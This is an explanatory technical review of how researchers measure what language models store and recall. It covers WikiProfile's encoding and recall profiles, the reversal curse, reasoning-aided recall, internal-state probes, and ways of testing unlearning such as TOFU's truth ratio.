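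Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It also rejected facts that might change or that a reader could easily guess, and used Google Search to find questions with more than one right answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed these checks. The researchers then read the 237 facts on which four leading models had each failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

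### The rules and the five profiles

Each model answers each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the responses. The question grade is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

A question's grade is the share of responses that are correct, leaving out refusals, partly correct answers and answers the grader can't judge. For example, three correct responses, one incorrect, two partly correct and two refusals give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. The model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. GPT-5 agreed with Gemini on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses, so the choice of grader probably matters little.

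Leaving out refusals makes little difference for ordinary models, but it could mislead in an unlearning test. A model that refused seven times and gave the right answer once would get a perfect grade, and a model that always refused would get no grade.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that include the Wikipedia text. It counts as known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues argue that one success is enough to show that the model stores a fact, but that someone who really knows a fact can state it however the question is worded and in either direction. Neither rule uses the multiple-choice questions.

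They test encoding without reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored. They test knowledge both with and without reasoning. The combinations of results give five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for four models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
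| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

In all, 13 models gave about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning reduced these shares to 11% and 12%.

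In the table, larger Gemma models seem to store more facts and recall a larger share of them, although Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that size does not necessarily improve recall. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, while Gemma 3 27B recalled 47%. Recall failures were more common in the larger model mainly because it had encoded many more facts.

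### How much of the gap comes from the rules

Passing one task out of two is much easier than passing four out of four, so the rules would produce a gap even if every task were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, and its results on different tasks are independent. Then the shares of facts that count as encoded and as known are

encoded = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

known = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%.

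This model has no particular trouble with recall, but the gap of 33 points is as large as GPT-5's.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because all the tasks concern the same fact. A model that can name the bassist when asked one way can probably name him when asked the other way. At the opposite extreme, if the model passed every task for 90% of facts and failed every task for the rest, it would score 90% on both measures and there would be no gap.

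GPT-5's results lie between these extremes. Of the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, compared with the roughly 61% expected if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other. Requiring both directions therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, since with only the direct questions GPT-5 would fail on 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%.

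Still, that 17% is hard to dismiss, because the direct questions have the same answers as the tasks with the Wikipedia text. The high encoding rate also doesn't seem to come from giving models two chances. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so that a single wrong response meant failure, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts.

The best evidence for recall failures comes from comparisons that score both conditions by the same rule. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 62% of facts without reasoning and about 84% with it, using the same weights. Twelve of the 13 models also recalled fewer of their encoded facts on reverse questions than on direct ones, which would be very unlikely if all the questions were equally hard.

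### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. They infer that the leading models store rare facts and that their main difficulty is recalling them.

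The rules exaggerate this contrast too. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of passing each task about a popular fact and an 85% chance for a rare one. Under the rules, 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones would count as encoded, but only 81% and 52% would count as known. The same ten-point difference in pass rate would appear as a gap of 2 points in storage and 29 points in recall.

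These facts are also fairly mainstream, since they come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested models on scholarly references instead and found that accuracy depends on a model's size and on how much of the training data covers the topic. It attributes errors to compressing unevenly distributed knowledge into limited capacity. Both accounts could be right, since GPT-5 may store nearly everything in the openings of Wikipedia pages and still lack many of the facts about river courses and minor publications in Li's hardest tiers.

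### The reversal curse

A model that learns a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by training GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each in 30 different phrasings. Some facts always appeared with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time on questions like who composed "Abyssal Melodies". Other facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-3 never gave the right name on questions like who directed "A Journey Through Time", and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

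The models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement appeared in the prompt. They had trouble only when they had to recall the fact from their weights.

Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the names of those parents and asked for the child, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training data mostly mentions the celebrity first, but they could not check.

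How a model is trained seems to matter. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. More data of the usual kind may not be enough. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens, because a few things get most of the mentions. To fix it, they propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names in their normal order.

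The gap is much smaller in WikiProfile than in these experiments, at nine points for GPT-5. One likely reason is that many texts besides the Wikipedia page state the same facts, some in the opposite order.

The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But the options put the right answer in the prompt, so a model can start from the band, Love and Money, and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the direction it learned. It could therefore answer correctly without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

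Unlearning evaluations should test each fact in both directions. If training on "A is B" barely affects a model's answers about B, training it to forget "A is B" may also leave "B is A" intact.

### Two wordings with no measurable difference

Calderon and colleagues found no effect of wording on WikiProfile results, whereas wording did affect results in the fill-in-the-blank tests on BERT. They compared the version of each question closest to Wikipedia with the conversational version, using direct questions, reverse questions and the multiple-choice forms of both. Testing 13 models with and without reasoning gave 104 comparisons, none of which was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

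Each comparison used the overall share of questions that a model passed under each of the two wordings, which can hide changes in the results for individual facts. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model passes 70 under both wordings, 10 only under the first, and 10 only under the second. It scores 80% under each wording, although the result depended on the wording for 20 questions. The consistency score that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT would detect this, because it compares the answers for each fact across wordings.

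The correction also makes small effects hard to detect. If the tests treated the two wordings as separate samples, an isolated difference would need to be about five points to count as significant. Stilted questions probably don't explain the recall gap, since the conversational versions were about as hard. But the result doesn't show that one wording is enough to tell whether a model knows a particular fact.

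### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the Gemini and GPT-5 models had encoded but did not know directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The second figure is less certain for the best models, because Gemini-3-Pro had only about 40 such facts.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. It also narrowed the gap between GPT-5's results on direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

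With reasoning, most of the models trained to reason became more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right and also more likely to get nearly all of them right. More varied answers can't be the main explanation, because variety makes a lucky right answer more likely but should also make a model less consistent. The Gemma models did show that pattern. They had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to think step by step, and they became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

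In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied what the reasoning does, using models that let them switch it on or off. They counted how many questions each model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this count for every model and question set tested. It helped about as much on simple questions as on those that need several steps, so breaking a question into parts does not seem to be the main benefit.

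Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation itself. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. Using the sentence only once helped less. More filler helped only up to a point (about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified), and filler never matched real reasoning over many attempts.

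The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

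On both question sets, lists of recalled facts consistently helped the model more than filler of the same length, though they rarely lead to the answer as directly as a list of nine kings leads to the tenth. On EntityQuestions, replacing the model's reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning.

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, which would explain some of this difference. But a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

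Even when a model is allowed to reason, a failure on WikiProfile doesn't prove that it can't recall the fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't reason as well as they can on recall questions by default, and that training can improve this. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) made direct recall more reliable with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The method works by reinforcing correct answers that the model already gives occasionally. A tester who sampled such a model only a few times before training might have concluded that it lacked the facts.

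These results give testers a reason to also let an unlearned model reason before it answers. If the model then answers correctly, however, it may have worked the answer out from related facts instead of recalling it.

### Does the source text reveal a fact or help the model guess it?

The Wikipedia text gives the model substantial clues to the answer, not just a reminder. For example, the passage about Love and Money gives the place and year the band formed, Glasgow in 1985, and names the three other founders. A model that knew enough about Scottish musicians of the time might guess Paterson without having learned that he helped form the band, and WikiProfile would still count the fact as encoded.

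Models can sometimes complete a passage that was not in their training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers find passages that a model can continue word for word, delete every exact copy from the training data and train again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists completions that models still produced after such filtering. Many are easy to predict, such as a series of dates that continues from Saturday, December 20 to Sunday, December 21.

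A bassist's name is much harder to predict, and WikiProfile's filters are meant to remove answers that are easy to predict. Gemini's instructions say to reject "South Africa" as the country where an airline is based if the text has already mentioned Johannesburg. But they allow "first modern Olympics" as the event that a refurbished stadium in Athens hosted, even though a model could plausibly infer this from general knowledge.

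The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so the text alone doesn't reveal most answers. This is only a partial check, because a larger model also knows more about bands, stadiums and other subjects, which would help it guess.

Much smaller hints raise the same problem. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer, such as "Vincent" for the actor Vincent Price, and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. The models also answered most of the corrected questions correctly when allowed to reason, which suggests they had often stored the answers.

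But "Vincent" rules out nearly every other actor, so Sok and colleagues don't treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had stored the fact. They also compared right first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the right tokens, even when these were not among their top choices. This is better evidence that the models recognised something, because it controls for how likely each first token was.

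An unlearning test that uses the Wikipedia passage needs a control too. If a reference model that never trained on the fact also completes the passage with Paterson's name, an unlearned model doing the same doesn't show that unlearning failed.

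## Facts visible only in a model's internal states: the Inside-Out study

WikiProfile estimates what a model stores from its answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read its internal states, which may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure how much factual knowledge of this kind three open models hold.

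### Ranking answers instead of checking one

They needed a definition of knowledge that works for both outputs and internal states. For each question they take a list of candidate answers, some correct and some incorrect, and give every candidate a score. The model's knowledge of the question is then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

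Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the candidates have these invented scores: "Mary Shelley" 0.60, "Percy Shelley" 0.20, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" 0.10, "Lord Byron" 0.05 and "Bram Stoker" 0.02. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. An ordinary test would give this model full marks because its top answer is right. But perfect knowledge requires K = 1, and this model falls short because it ranks Percy Shelley above a correct form of Mary Shelley's name. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5.

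The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. To save computation, the experiment used only one wording for each.

K also depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which determine what it writes. An internal score can use anything the network computes. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score does.

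### Three external scores and a classifier

Inside-Out tests three external scores. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This puts long names at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token name scores 0.5 and a three-token name scores 0.125. The length-normalised version takes the nth root of the product for an n-token name, so both names score 0.5. For the third score, P(True), the model checks an answer instead of writing one. The prompt shows the question and a candidate answer and offers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the score is the probability of "A" relative to "B".

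The internal score comes from a linear probing classifier. The model reads the question followed by a candidate, and the classifier takes the internal state at one layer, a list of thousands of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on. It computes

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With just two numbers, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Training adjusts the weights so that correct answers score close to 1 and incorrect ones close to 0. Researchers like linear classifiers because they can only weigh and add up what the layer already contains. Gekhman and colleagues trained one for each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

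The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
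| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW". P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a success. Only the classifier ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by its scores Gemma knows this fact perfectly. But K depends only on the order of the scores, and the classifier gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so a rule that favoured any answer repeating a word from the question would get 8/8 too.

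### The size of the gap

The questions came from Wikidata triples with four relations: whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a work. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unique. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. For each question, the model produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers, plus one built by taking the most probable token at every step. The Wikidata answer was missing from these for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

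An LLM graded the candidate answers as correct or incorrect. In a hand check of 1,080 grades, its accuracy was above 99%, though most of the cases were easy. About 9% of the manufacturers it accepted were wrong. Such errors matter most for counts of perfect knowledge, because a single wrong label can lower a K of 1 or raise a lower K to 1.

The classifier gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. (If the classifier gave a K of 0.70 and the best external score gave 0.50, the relative gap would be 40%.) P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well for that model.

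For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate once it was added to the list. A stricter count in the paper, which includes only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%, is 7.2%. Luck can explain only a few of these cases, because a random score would rank the right answer above 100 wrong candidates only about 1% of the time.

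Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose answers. The table shows how often each method chose a correct one.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Most probable of the 1,000 samples | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Highest classifier score among the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

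Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least here. K counts every pair of answers, including those far down the list, so a classifier can raise K a lot without changing which answer comes first. Gemma's 57% gap doesn't mean it could answer 57% more questions if someone found a way to bring out what it stores.

### What else could the classifier have learned?

A classifier might do well because it has learned what correct answers tend to look like. For example, it could learn that large record labels are the correct answer more often than small ones, without using any information about the musician.

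The design rules out several shortcuts of this kind. No training question appears in the test, and for marriages, nobody who is the subject of a training question is the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The wrong candidates are the model's own mistakes, so the classifier can't succeed just by rejecting absurd answers. Because K compares answers to the same question, recognising easy questions doesn't help.

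Gekhman and colleagues also trained the classifier mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing a right answer with a wrong one the model gave to the same question. Earlier studies often trained on whatever answers the model gave, right or wrong. Most right answers then come from questions the model can usually answer, and most wrong ones from questions it usually can't, so a classifier may learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones rather than right answers from wrong ones. They did not test whether the earlier approach would have changed their results.

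The classifier may still have learned partly to prefer standard names, because of how its training examples were chosen. Every correct example was the model's first choice and matched Wikidata's form of the name, while the wrong examples were sampled at a setting that makes unlikely wording much more common. The reference answers added to the test were also standard names from Wikidata, so this preference could have raised their scores. A simple control would be to show the model each candidate without the question, or with a different question. If the classifier still ranked the right answer first, it could not be detecting knowledge of that fact. *Inside-Out* doesn't report such a control.

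Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran both versions of it on logic problems. They gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights some premises and a proposed conclusion, and trained a classifier on its internal states to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They measured success by AUC, which is like K but compares correct and incorrect cases across the whole test instead of within one question. Chance is again 0.5. The classifier scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another problem and 0.817 with none, so much of its success came from the wording of the conclusions. It also used information beyond that wording, because on invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, it scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

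They also had models write their own conclusions, and found that ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the internal states did. The wording is probably a weaker clue to correctness in *Inside-Out*, where a wrong spouse's name looks much like a right one, but finding out how much weaker would require running the control.

Villuri and colleagues also object that most "hidden" knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 problems, half of which had invalid conclusions, because it always scored "YES" above "NO". Yet the gap between the two scores was usually larger when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.887). Counting an answer as "YES" only when the gap was large enough raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to internal states. The classifier's AUC was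 still higher, by 0.076 for this model and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion weights.

This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, because P(True) ranks answers by the model's probabilities, and a constant bias towards "correct" does not change the ranking. But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the classifier to beat every external score, and the study tested only three. A better checking prompt might narrow the gap, as P(True) did for Llama.

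A different control is to train the classifier on another model's internal states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus*, using classifiers that read only the question and predict whether a given model will answer it correctly. On factual questions, another model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. This doesn't rule out a signal specific to one model, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the questions, so a state that predicts one model's success also predicts another's. On the questions where they differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Some of the information these classifiers use therefore seems specific to the model, but predicting whether a model will be right is easier than picking out the right answer.

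Calderon and colleagues accept that the facts are in the weights but suspect that the model would generate them in the right context. If so, reading internal states is not the only way to find them. All 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* were answers to the same question in the same wording, without reasoning. A model that never generates "Volvo Buses" under those conditions might do so in the middle of a passage about buses.

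### Decoding answers from unlearned models

If a model can store a fact without ever producing it, its answers alone can't confirm that unlearning removed the fact. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in unlearned models, using a probe that generates text instead of a classifier that scores it.

A language model's last layer, the output layer, turns the final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers attached a copy of this layer to each layer of the unlearned model in turn and trained the copy to produce the forget set's answers from that layer's internal states, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

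They also proved that an output layer can conceal information completely. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the internal state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, nothing stored along that direction can affect the output. More generally, for a fact stored along one direction, and under some assumptions about noise,

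information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × V,

where ε measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the token scores, and V is how much the state varies along it from one fact to another. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however clearly the internal state records the fact. The proof shows that unlearning could work by hiding facts in this way. Whether real methods do so is a question for the experiments.

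Those covered three forget sets: 400 questions about 20 invented authors (from a test called TOFU), 100 news passages and 100 questions about news (MUSE-News), and questions about hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio). One news question asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish, and the right answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, a widely used method related to gradient ascent, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights answered 2004. The copy attached to layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. It also produced 2005 after unlearning with two variants of NPO, where the models had answered 2001 and 2000.

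The paper plots the results for each layer without listing the numbers. For the news passages, NPO cut the overlap between the model's continuation and the true text from 56.3 to 0.3 on a 100-point scale, and two other methods cut it to zero. The probes still recovered a good deal of the text at several layers. On the news questions, the probes did better than the models' outputs only in the last few layers. On TOFU, nearly all the methods left more information in the internal states than in the outputs.

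In the biology results, how thorough an unlearning method looked depended on the type of probe. RMU, which pushes internal states for the forget set away from their old values, had looked the most thorough. Accuracy on the original four-option questions was 31.2% after RMU and 42.5% after NPO, and an earlier study's linear classifiers had found little in the RMU model's internal states. But the text-writing probes recovered more after RMU than after NPO. A model can therefore lose the ability to pick the right option while a probe can still write the answer from its internal states.

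On two of the tests, the models' outputs still revealed some of the facts they were meant to unlearn. Scores on the news questions fell from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. On TOFU, scored by whether the model's answer implies the right one, the original model got only 26.7, and the existing methods reduced this to between 15.6 and 22.4. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was 84.3 for the original model and 96.7 after RMU. A tester could have found signs of failed unlearning here by asking each question repeatedly, without looking inside the model.

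### The missing reference model

The researchers compared their probes with the unlearned models' outputs and with the original model. They do not report running the probes on a reference model, so some of the recovered answers may come from the probes' training.

The risk is real because the probe trains on most of the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, and the paper doesn't say whether it kept an author's questions together in the split. If it split them at random, about 16 would go into training and four into the test. A probe that had learned an author's country and genre from the 16 could answer some of the other four from those hints alone. The probe can also store many such hints because an output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, while a linear classifier has a single row. Training the same probe on a reference model would show how much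 such hints can raise the score.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for image recognition. Four of the unlearning methods it tested reduced accuracy on a forgotten class of images to almost zero, yet linear classifiers trained on the networks' internal states still recognised 70% to 83% of those images. The study also ran the same classifiers on a retrained network.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called PARS. It trains probes at four layers to extract the forget set and adjusts the model so that even the best probes do badly, while an ordinary unlearning method works on the outputs. After PARS, the probe at layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the question about the stag party. Layer 28 is one of the four layers PARS trained against, so PARS should look best there. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the introduction, they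 claim perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% cut in leakage over 64 samples, but their results table lists 13.0 for forgetting, where zero would be perfect, and a leakage score of 73.7, about 13% below the original model's.

Even consistent figures would show only that PARS works against probes like those it trained against. A different probe might still recover the facts, and the weights may hold information that no probe of the internal states detects.

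## Baselines for unlearning: invented facts in TOFU and real facts in SUITE

The probes in the previous section would be easier to interpret next to a reference model that never learned the facts, but making one for facts learned in pretraining takes too much compute. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by teaching a model invented facts about 200 fictional authors, then testing whether unlearning could remove what it had learned about some of them. The model learns these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so repeating that round without the authors to be forgotten produces a reference model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning methods.

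GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author, or 4,000 in all. The researchers gave it each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' jobs, along with words from the titles of real books. When they left these choices to GPT-4 in an earlier attempt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "whispers" and "shadows". A model could have guessed many facts about such authors without being trained on them.

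Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on five passes through the questions and answers. To check that the models had learned the facts, they used ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that a response reproduces in the same order. Llama's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and Phi's from 0.44 to 0.87.

The scores before fine-tuning are well above zero, although neither model could have known about the invented authors. One likely reason is that the answers repeat much of the question. For example, the reference answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten words, so a model that gives the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of them and scores 0.8. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead checked whether a response implies the right answer, and their original TOFU model scored only 26.7 out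 of 100. The measured baseline therefore depends on the scoring method, even when the tester has taught the model the facts.

TOFU has three forget sets, with 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The remaining authors form the retain set.

### The truth ratio

To compare the unlearned model with the reference model, Maini and colleagues use a measure called the truth ratio. It compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to the right one:

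R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) / P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length).

The average covers five wrong answers, which GPT-4 wrote by changing the fact and keeping the rest of the sentence. The exponent adjusts for length, as the length-normalised score in *Inside-Out* does. The right answer is paraphrased ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the exact sentence it used. An unlearning method could also lower the probability of that exact sentence while the model still favours the right genre.

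Suppose the adjusted probability is 0.60 for the right answer and averages 0.30 for the wrong ones. The ratio is then 0.5, and the model clearly favours the right answer. If unlearning changes the two figures to 0.40 and 0.38, the ratio rises to 0.95, which suggests that the model no longer knows the answer. But a model that never learned about Montenegro won't necessarily have a ratio of exactly 1. Its ratio might be 0.8 on this question, because historical fiction is a common genre, and 1.3 on a question whose right answer is unusual. The reference model, which never learned the facts, shows which ratios to expect.

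### Testing whether two models differ

Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with each model, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is x or lower, and let F_R(x) be the same share for the reference model. The test uses the largest gap between them:

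D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

If 50% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.7, compared with 30% of the reference model's, the gap at 0.7 is 0.2. The test converts the largest gap at any value into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A low forget quality means the test detects a difference between the two models, so unlearning has failed.

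The test gives the expected results on models whose training data is known. When Maini and colleagues compared a Llama model trained on all 200 authors with a reference model that was not trained on 20 of them, the p-value on questions about those 20 was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Comparisons between reference models trained on different shares of the authors gave p-values from 0.77 to 0.99 on authors absent from both training sets.

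A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one, because it means only that the test found no difference. With n questions for each model, the paper's formula simplifies to

p ≈ 2 × e^(−nD²).

For a gap of 0.2, p is about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. An unlearned model that differs from the reference model by the same amount would therefore pass on the smallest forget set and fail badly on the largest. (The formula also treats the questions as independent, although 20 of them concern each author.)

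TOFU tested four simple unlearning methods: gradient ascent, two methods that combined it with a term meant to protect the retain set, and one that trained the model to give answers such as "I'm not sure". None of them reached a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference, when the task was to forget two authors, even though the small number of questions made that threshold easier to reach. On the larger forget sets, some models had high forget quality but were no longer usable. One unlearned model, asked what was next for an invented author, wrote about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

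Such a model can pass the test because it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality next to model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine results from three measures, each taken on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one result is low. With eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

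Later methods did better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors, though the test is least able to find a difference on this forget set. On the larger sets, the other methods in that study scored much lower on ROUGE than the reference model because their responses were mostly nonsense.

### Advantages and costs of invented facts

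When facts are invented, a tester knows where the model learned each one and how often it appeared in training, because no overlooked web page repeats it. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a developer to delete what the model learned from it. They doubt that forgetting a former US president would have a clear meaning, because so many documents mention such a person.

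TOFU's main drawback is that the model learns the facts in an unusual way, after all of pretraining and always as answers to questions. Facts in pretraining data appear in many wordings and alongside related facts, so a method that removes facts learned the TOFU way may not remove them. TOFU also provides an exact list of what the unlearning method should keep, which nobody has for a real model.

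Fine-tuning on the invented authors can damage the model before unlearning begins. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) found that this fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Because the model has already lost some general ability, it is harder to tell how much an unlearning method destroys.

### Real people and real events

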